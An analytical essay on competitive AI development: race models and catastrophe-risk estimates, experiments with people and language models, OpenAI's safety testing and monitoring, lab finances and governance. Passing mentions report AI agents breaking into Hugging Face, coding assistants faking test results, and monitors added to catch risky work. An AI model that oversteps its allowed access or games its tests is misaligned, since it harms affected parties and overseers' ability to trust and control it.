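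In Gan's model, requiring more safety research lowers the risk much less than a common rule on research does. When companies know more about safety, each month of delay reduces the hazard less, so they speed up. If a quarter of their compute goes to safety, they put all the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. A real company probably wouldn't go that far, because it needs revenue, which Gan leaves out of the companies' payoffs. With the same 25 percent safety share, adding a common rule on research lowers the risk to 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects the race to stay as fast as before under the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

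*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives 25 percent as a possible minimum. It pairs this with a requirement to spend 70 percent of compute on outside customers, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. The full proposal is therefore closer to a common rule than to the safety requirement in the table.

It is hard to imagine any government holding its companies back for 69 months while foreign rivals carried on. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. If the delay is capped at 12 months, the best common rule still leaves a 47 percent risk and brings about 40 percent of the improvement that an uncapped rule would. The 69-month path also requires compute to keep doubling every six months, a nearly 2,900-fold increase, while companies use almost none of it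 for capability research.

### How much of the gap comes from the contest

If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. Under the common rule it would fall to 5.8 percent. The first drop is 91 percent as large as the second, which suggests that the contest accounts for nearly all of the difference in risk between racing and following the common rule.

The order of removal matters, though. If each company first counts all the hazard its research adds for its rivals, while still competing for the prize, its hurdle drops to 2.75 percent and the risk to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that closes only the last 39 percent of the gap. The answers differ because the two forces multiply each other. With the contest alone, a company loses 2.5 percent by delaying a month, and the hazard externality turns this into 7.5 percent because each company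 counts only a third of the danger.

The contest also matters less if the danger is smaller. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed.

| | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap that closes if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Part that closes if it goes after the hazard externality | 39% | 20% |
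| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

Weakening the contest would reduce the risk even if nobody could end it. With the 75 percent baseline, making a head start half as decisive lowers the research share to 8 percent and the risk to 49 percent. That risk is slightly higher than under the common rule with a 12-month cap.

### One company slows alone

If one company alone adopts the common rule's 0.06 percent research share, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, which achieves about 27 percent of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound all three companies. If one company instead cuts its research to only 10 percent, the risk is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

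Most of the improvement comes from the company's own restraint. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent, because each company's models contribute a third of the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that only the most advanced firm creates danger. Which assumption is better depends on whether three similar models at three companies are more dangerous than one.

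The rivals slow a little because each now expects to win the prize about half the time, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. But Gan shows that if the prize were smaller relative to the rest of a company's value, rivals would react to a small step back by speeding up.

A company might hesitate to adopt the common rule because, by Gan's formulas, it loses about a fifth of its expected payoff if it does so alone, while each rival's payoff more than doubles. If all three companies adopt the rule, each one's payoff more than triples. But if one then raises its research share to 5 percent while the other two keep to the rule, its payoff rises by roughly another 70 percent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, at least when each company picks one research share for the whole period and can't respond to what the others do.

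### More companies

With two companies instead of three, the research share falls to 11 percent, takeoff lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53 percent. With four or five, companies put all the compute they can into capability research, takeoff lasts 14.6 months and the risk is 81 percent. Each additional company gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and leads each company to count a smaller part of the total danger.

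To isolate the effect on incentives, Gan assumes in these comparisons that the industry's hazard at any given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company instead adds its own hazard, companies may each do less research in response, but the total risk still rises in every case tested as the number of companies increases from one to five.

Gan's model can't show whether more competition takes resources away from safety, because the safety share is fixed and any extra resources for research come from serving customers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets firms choose between speed and safety. In its model, when a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, more of the pool goes into speed and catastrophe becomes more likely. Both models imply that having more companies makes the race more dangerous, even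 though new companies bring their own compute in Gan's model and share the fixed pool in the other.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of competitors, firms race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. In an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda gives the same explanation as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part. Extra resources always speed firms up, but below that critical number they can also make the outcome safer, because firms put some of them into safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

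The two models give different results for a firm that slows down on its own. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too, which can leave everyone better off, including that firm. In Gan's baseline, rivals also slow down, but so little that a company that slows all the way to the common rule's pace ends up worse off.

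Competition doesn't always add speed. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it privately first. A first-mover advantage can make both release too early. But if private testing reveals little and the two systems are similar, each firm may prefer to let the other go first and learn from what happens. Fewer systems then come out early than would be best for the two firms together. This result depends on firms being able to withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, so it has little bearing on a loss of control that nobody could reverse.

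### Publishing everything

Companies would also slow down, according to Gan, if they all published their capability findings immediately. Every discovery would reach rivals at once, so research would no longer improve any company's chance of winning the prize. All the companies would also be working from one shared frontier, so each company's research would bring forward everyone's arrival and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each company would then weigh the two just as a common rule does. Research would fall to the common rule's 0.06 percent, compared with 0.33 percent if only the contest disappeared.

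Part of the contest would return if companies delayed publishing or kept some research secret. Foreign rivals could also use whatever the companies published. The AI Futures Project favors publishing all AI research under an international agreement but is less keen on the United States doing so alone. For a domestic slowdown, it recommends publishing mainly safety research, though it says the best choice depends partly on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

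### What the numbers rest on

The 75 percent, the 18 months and the three companies all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The group offers the 75 percent "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

Nobody has measured the strength of the contest either. Gan assumes that racing companies put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, then sets the contest to whatever strength makes them choose that share. The model therefore can't show that the contest is strong, only that discounting and the hazard externality are too weak to explain a 50 percent share if companies know the danger is 75 percent.

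Companies might instead race because they think the danger is much smaller. In the model, if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push companies past a 50 percent research share, even without a contest. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are lower, at 5 to 10 percent, but they aren't directly comparable because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff. Even at a full-speed risk of 5 percent, the model's companies would do slightly better by all slowing down, but that stops being true at about 4 percent.

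The fit also fails if a full-speed takeoff would last less than about 13 months. The same total danger is then packed into fewer months, so each month at a given capability is more dangerous and hurrying through avoids more danger. With a nine-month takeoff, a company whose rivals choose 50 percent does better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can, and no contest strength makes 50 percent its best choice. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, companies still race at the maximum of 95 percent with a 9- or 12-month takeoff.

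The whole case for delay depends on how much protection safety research provides, and Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this. If safety research were only three quarters as productive as the baseline assumes, racing companies would develop at maximum speed and the risk would reach 89 percent. If it provided no protection, a month of delay would only add a month of exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

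## Evidence that people and firms take more risk under competition

Gan's simulation and the game-theory models show what companies would do if they responded to their payoffs as assumed. Real people may be more cautious or more reckless than that.

### A race for a £2 prize

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this with a game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited players online, paired them at random and asked each to run a company racing a rival for "technological supremacy". In all, 340 people finished.

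In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also paid a few points:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, because each round from the fifth onward had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

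A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, while losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

These rules make it very tempting to take a small risk. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent maximum, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step, runs a 10 percent risk of a setback and can expect about 99 points. But if both choose Unsafe in every round, each can expect only about 7 points.

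After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. They had also expected players' taste for risk, which they measured with a choice of gambles before the race, to affect their choices in the game, but it didn't.

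Of the other patterns, the clearest was that players copied their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. In a regression that allows for this, the figure drops to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant and depends on which other factors the regression includes. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

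The experiment had no comparison group of people who developed the technology without a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. The setback also hurt only the player who caused it, so the game leaves out risks to other people. People may also treat a £2 prize very differently from a company worth hundreds of billions.

### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, repeated the game with language models as the players. Each of seven models played against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

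Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, while GPT-5-nano's choices hardly changed with the risk. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, but it was the best predictor for only some of the models.

Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as very cautious in some of the models' instructions and as loving risk in others. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

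It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail for a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. The game results are therefore weak evidence about how companies would behave. They do show that the same payoffs can produce very different play, which is a reason not to predict a company's behavior from its incentives alone.

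### Scientists who race to publish

Better evidence on competition itself comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the first team to publish a structure gets more of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied more than 20,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each one on how well it fits the experimental data. These scores gave them an objective measure of quality.

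Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only facts scientists would have known before starting, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it. They call this prediction the structure's potential. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

Teams were about 60 percent more likely to race each other to finish a high-potential structure than a low-potential one. Scientists finished high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than low-potential ones, which typically took nearly 22 months. The high-potential structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly enough to move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

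The quality gap could arise because important proteins are harder to work on. Adjusting for protein size shrinks the gap by only about 10 percent, but size may not capture all of the difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as wide a range of proteins as possible. These groups have much less reason to race, and they publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists.

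The structural-genomics groups took slightly longer over high-potential structures than over low-potential ones. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but by about 0.26 standard deviations, less than among other scientists. If that smaller drop occurred because high-potential structures are harder to solve, competition explains the rest of the drop among other scientists. On this reasoning, competition led scientists to finish high-potential structures more than four months sooner and lowered the quality of those structures by about 0.4 standard deviations. The true effect on quality could be larger, because the structural-genomics groups may race a little too.

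Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked some to imagine a project that almost certainly had no competitor, and others to imagine one that almost certainly did. The first group expected to spend 17 months on the project, while the second expected to spend 11. The second group also scored 3.4 percent lower on a measure of planned checks, such as repeating key experiments. In a larger survey covering other sciences, competition shortened the planned time in every field and reduced the planned checks in most.

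The survey varied competition at random, so it supports a causal claim better than the archive does. But only about one in ten of the structural biologists replied, and they described what they would do in a hypothetical case. They said they would cut the time by a third but the checks by only a little. A company that speeds up a great deal may cut its safety work much less than its development time, or much more.

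Even a modest reward for finishing first can make people rush. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams of biologists who were beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, though the winners got more attention. If AI companies have much more to gain by coming first, as Gan assumes, they may rush more than the biologists did.

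On the other hand, AI companies employ people to look for dangers, and they have more reason to avoid an accident than a biologist has to avoid a blurry protein structure. However, haste in AI could lead to an irreversible loss of control. In biology, later teams made up about three quarters of the quality lost through racing, though Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

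### Shorter safety testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), another summary of the story, adds that the newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter and that the tests had become less thorough.

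When a journalist later asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI tests for and guards against severe risks. That reply doesn't settle whether the reported times were right.

Eight sources make it fairly likely that testing got shorter. The effect on safety is harder to judge. Shorter tests aren't always worse, because automated tests can do in days some work that would take people months. But the complaint about thoroughness suggests that the tests got worse as well as shorter.

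The reports also link the cuts to competition, but they don't show what OpenAI would have done without rivals. A company without rivals might still skimp on testing, since it bears only part of the danger. The reports date from April 2025, so they can't show how long OpenAI tests its models in late 2026.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's own documents give more direct evidence that rivals matter. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, also from April 2025, the company considers what it would do if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its answer is that "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI sets four conditions. It would first

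- confirm that the risks had really changed,
- say publicly that it was making an adjustment,
- judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

These conditions make the clause much narrower than a promise to match whatever a rival does. But OpenAI itself decides whether they are met, and the third gives it a lot of discretion. A company could reason that once a dangerous system is already on the market, a second one adds little risk. If several companies reasoned this way, one careless release could lead them all to lower their standards.

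The clause's threat of a response could also deter rivals from acting recklessly, as the threat of retaliation does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The threat works only if a rival would lose something by setting off the response, and a company that is already behind and short of money may not care.

The clause proves that OpenAI wanted the option of responding to rivals, but not that it has used that option. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that in the same update the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That could reflect competition or, equally, a change of mind about which dangers belong in the framework.

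OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was still in force in 2026. When OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In the newer document, OpenAI says it will continue to "use and evolve" the older one, so the wording about rivals may change from the April 2025 version. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026.

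### When being careful pays

Competition can also make companies more careful if customers avoid unreliable products, courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, or accidents damage their reputations. There is little direct evidence of how strong these pressures are in the AI industry. Some comes from Amodei, who says rivals copied Anthropic's practices to attract recruits, but he has an obvious interest in saying so.

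The game offers a rough test of liability, because the setback works like a penalty on a reckless winner. Players chose Unsafe about 8 percentage points less often when the maximum was 60 percent than when it was 10 percent, and raising it to 90 percent made no further difference. The 8-point drop is uncertain because Domingos and Han ran the 10 percent version later than the others, and about 70 percent of its players came from South Africa, compared with about a quarter in the 60 percent version.

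Domingos and Han also built a model in which players gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most, and it predicts that the penalty should have mattered far more. With its main settings, players choose Unsafe 98 percent of the time when the maximum is 60 percent and 2 percent of the time when it is 90 percent. A company with lawyers and insurers might behave more like the model than people playing for £2 do, but it can't lose more to liability than it is worth.

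Structural biology shows that demand for quality doesn't always influence the people doing the work. Drug designers need accurate protein structures, and Hill and Stein found that more drugs target proteins with better structures. Although anyone can look up a structure's quality scores, about 35 percent of the structures from ordinary labs missed a standard that researchers have proposed for drug design. The scientists who made them were competing mainly for credit from other scientists, and being first helped them get it. AI companies sell to the people who use their models, so those customers have more influence than drug designers do, at least over faults they notice.

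Reputation may matter only after something has gone wrong. Hill and Stein mention the clinical trial of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine, in which the company accidentally gave some volunteers half doses, probably because of extreme time pressure. Scientists said that the mistake eroded their confidence in the results. The prospect of losing that confidence hadn't prevented the mistake, even in an industry with strict regulators.

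Many experts consider competition dangerous but expect ordinary precautions to help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. If organizations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave competitive races a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical precautions, their estimate fell to between 5 and 10 percent. These figures are opinions, and the experts had no more data than anyone else on how much competition changes what AI companies do.

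## How investors, debts and boards limit a company's freedom to slow

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development costs nothing, so a firm can slow down without running short of money. But frontier companies sign contracts for compute years before they know how much they will earn, so one that wants to slow down may be unable to afford it.

### Paying for compute in advance

In the early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute if AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners were only a year or two away. Amodei replied that data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, so he already had to choose how much compute Anthropic would have in 2027. Anthropic's revenue was roughly $10 billion a year and had been growing about tenfold annually, a rate that would bring it to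 $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But if the company bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, it would go bankrupt. It would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the tenfold growth came a year late.

Amodei therefore buys less compute and accepts that Anthropic may sometimes have more customers than it can serve. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he said in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so growth should be higher about nine times in ten. This caution also gives Anthropic some room to slow down, because a company prepared for disappointing growth can survive giving up some growth on purpose, though it can't use the same reserve for both.

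Revenue also depends on having new models to sell. Amodei told Patel that a company can't stop training models and only serve its current ones, because it would fall behind and lose its customers. Patel guessed that such a company would stay profitable for about two months.

If a company delays its next model, it could therefore lose customers to a rival with a better one, and its revenue could fall short of the bills it agreed to when it expected to grow. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or quit with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay for much of its compute whether or not it uses it. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

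By November 10, 2026, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute and the infrastructure around it. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second. Four quarters like the third would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the first year's obligations. Anthropic's revenue therefore has to grow just to cover those obligations, even before salaries.

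### What a delay could cost

An invented example shows how quickly a delay can turn a profit into a loss. A company starts the year with annualized revenue of $50 billion, which grows smoothly and triples by December, bringing in about $91 billion over the year. Its only cost is $85 billion for compute, fixed in advance. Suppose it postpones its next model, and revenue stays flat during the delay and then grows at the original rate.

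| Length of delay | Income over the year | Profit or loss | Annual rate of revenue in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $91 billion | $6 billion profit | $150 billion |
| Six weeks | $81 billion | $4 billion loss | $132 billion |
| Three months | $71 billion | $14 billion loss | $114 billion |
| Six months | $58 billion | $27 billion loss | $87 billion |

A delay of just over three weeks eliminates the whole profit. Delays cost this much because the company is growing so fast. A three-month delay adds three months of revenue at the January rate but removes the original last three months of the year, when the company would have been earning nearly three times as much. If revenue were growing by only 20 percent a year, the same delay would cost about $2 billion instead of $20 billion.

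The example makes the harsh assumption that a late model stops all growth. Customers may keep finding new uses for the current model, especially if it is still among the best. The company can also switch compute from training to serving customers. By Kahn's account, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, and only $2.4 billion on serving its models. A pause in training could therefore free a lot of capacity, though that would help only if customers wanted to buy it.

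Slowing down could save money for a while. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo reports that Anthropic attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations. If some of the short-notice compute went to research, a slower Anthropic would have needed less of it.

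If all companies slowed down together, they wouldn't lose customers to a rival's newer model, but they would still have to pay their bills. They signed their contracts expecting better models to bring in new business, so a rule that delayed those models could leave all of them short of money at once. Suppliers might agree to later payments, since a bankrupt customer is worth little to them, but a government planning such a rule would be wise to ask them first.

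### Where the money comes from

A company must pay its suppliers and lenders by certain dates, but it doesn't have to return shareholders' money. Selling shares therefore gives it more freedom to slow down, while signing compute contracts reduces that freedom. Anthropic has sold a lot of shares and signed contracts for a lot of compute.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the October prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The company then expected to net about $117 billion from its listing and a simultaneous private share sale, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The two sums total roughly $248 billion, three and a half times the first year's compute bills, which then rise to an average of about $117 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic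 therefore has the cash to survive a delay of several months, but would struggle if its revenue stopped growing for years.

Some of Anthropic's shareholders are also its suppliers. Zinner reports that Broadcom, which provides computing equipment and offers to finance some of the payments for it, bought about $1 billion of stock. Google bought about $10 billion, which halved the $20 billion in financing that Anthropic could still request from it. A supplier profits when Anthropic uses more compute, so it may dislike a slowdown even if an ordinary shareholder would be patient. Most of the suppliers' stock carries no votes, so they have little say as shareholders and more influence through the prices and credit they offer.

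Amodei has said that a pause isn't possible, partly because proposing even a slight slowdown leaves him with "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me." That capital belongs to far more people than Anthropic's investors. Roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Owners of those stocks could press one company to hurry, and could also lobby against a law that slowed every company.

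An investor who owns shares in all the leading companies has less reason to want a race than an investor in only one. The diversified investor gains nothing when one company wins the prize in Gan's simulation instead of another, and so should prefer the slower common rule. But a typical fund also owns shares in chipmakers and data center builders, which profit from the race whoever wins.

The sharp fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 could strengthen or weaken the pressure to race. A company worth $1.5 trillion can raise $50 billion by selling about 3 percent of itself. If its value halves, it has to sell nearly 7 percent to raise the same amount, while its compute bills stay the same. Its managers then have more reason to release a product quickly to bring in revenue. But discouraged investors also fund fewer new data centers, which leaves the whole industry with less compute to race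 with.

The extra pressure would probably come before any slowdown, because data centers take a year or two to build and those already under way would still open. A long fall would also affect companies unequally. It could slow Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend more on raising money, but leave Google and Meta free to race, because they can pay for much of their AI work out of advertising profits.

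At least one frontier company could still raise money easily that autumn. Anthropic sold shares in its initial public offering at $83 each, above the range it had expected, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an IPO (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

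### Who can order a slowdown

A company's board of directors appoints and removes the chief executive and can decide whether to train or release a model. American directors owe duties to the company and its stockholders, but judges rarely overturn a decision that directors made in good faith, with proper information and no conflict of interest. A board could defend a slowdown as protection against lawsuits, lost customers or a disaster that would destroy the company. Directors who slow down are therefore more likely to be voted out than to lose in court, so their freedom to slow down depends largely on who elects them.

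Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its stockholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors can therefore consider the danger that the company's AI poses to outsiders. But under Delaware law only stockholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance, so outsiders can't force them to consider it. OpenAI's main company is also a public benefit corporation.

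Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives some power to trustees who are meant to have no financial stake in the company. A special class of stock lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Trust also receives advance notice of certain important decisions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. The Trust could then choose directors who would block the decision.

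The Trust hasn't always had the majority it is entitled to. In early October 2026 it had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, but one of those four had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three elected by stockholders, with Amodei, the chief executive, holding the deciding vote in a tie.

Others may also be able to overrule the Trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued before the listing that stockholders could apparently change or abolish it, and complained that Anthropic hadn't published the details. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. The October prospectus gave the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, and Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. He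 expects the Trust to run the company only once enough founders have left.

There is no public record of the Trust using its power to slow anything. Amodei presented the six-week training delay of November 2026 as the company's own decision. Because of the founders' votes, outside shareholders would find it hard to punish him for the delay unless the Trust or the other founders also turned against him.

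The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appoints the main company's directors. Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. One critic told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask to change the agreement if the company's structure makes it hard to list on the stock market.

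There is no public record of the Foundation halting a release either. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but it cited a lack of candor, and he returned four days later under pressure from employees and investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). OpenAI's management, however, has itself stopped work. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios.

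**The founders of Meta and Alphabet** have more direct control of their companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half of those at Alphabet, Google's parent company, because their shares carry ten votes each. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces part of Anthropic's share structure to such arrangements.

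These founders could slow AI development even if most other shareholders objected, and their advertising businesses would help cover the costs. There is no public record of them using their votes this way. Hassabis, who is open to a joint pause, doesn't control Alphabet. Founders with this much power can't plausibly blame impatient shareholders for the pace of development, and if they want to race, other shareholders are unable to stop them.

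### What happens when a company goes public

If pressure from outside investors is a large part of why companies keep racing, a stock market listing should make slowing down harder. A listed company must publish quarterly results, which anyone can compare with a rival's. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes a scenario in which OpenAI releases a stronger chatbot, analysts decide that Anthropic has been too slow and too safe, and angry investors confront Anthropic's managers on the next earnings call.

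Altman seems to have taken this kind of worry seriously. In September 2026 he ruled out listing OpenAI that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Chen, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year*). He said he was waiting because OpenAI wanted to put safety and alignment first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). The decision gave up a chance to raise money, so it is better evidence of concern than a speech would be. But OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait, including doubts about how much investors would pay for shares in a company with its unusual structure. A private company also still has investors and compute bills, and staying private doesn't by itself slow research.

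Anthropic made the opposite choice and began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it wouldn't slow its development alone, and that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. Eleven days after the listing, it announced the training delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened.

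So a newly listed company can announce a delay without its share price collapsing. But the rise doesn't show that investors wanted the delay. Rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some buyers may have been betting on that. Others may have thought the company would lose few customers in six weeks, or been reassured that it was protecting its most valuable secrets.

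Anthropic also told investors on the front page of its prospectus that it has a duty to balance profit against other people's interests, so they had little excuse for expecting profit to come first. Investors who dislike that duty can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money later. The pressure would be much greater if a long delay let a rival take Anthropic's customers just as the company needed more cash for its compute bills.

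## Who pays for alignment work and what goes unfunded

Companies readily fund some alignment work because it helps sell their products. Customers want a coding assistant that does what they ask and doesn't fake its test results. When researchers make a model better at this, their company gains customers and keeps the revenue.

The same people may therefore work on safety and on the product. Anthropic's web page *Alignment* describes a research team that studies the risks of AI models and also designs the persona of Claude, the company's assistant. Start-ups can also find buyers for this kind of work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, which does interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

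### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance that a developer accepts to get an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. If an unaligned model would earn $100 million after costs and an aligned one $90 million, the tax is $10 million. If the aligned model would earn $110 million, the tax is negative, and even a company that cares only about profit will choose alignment.

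InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced in 2022, is the classic case of a negative alignment tax. OpenAI used people's ratings of GPT-3's answers to train the model further to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. The new models did worse on some standard language tests, but customers cared more about useful answers.

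OpenAI has since accepted a positive tax. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, it began running a new monitoring system on its riskiest work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI says it won't bill customers for this. A covered training run that would have cost $100 million now costs about $120 million. If OpenAI can't get more chips, it gets about 17 percent less training from the ones it uses for that work.

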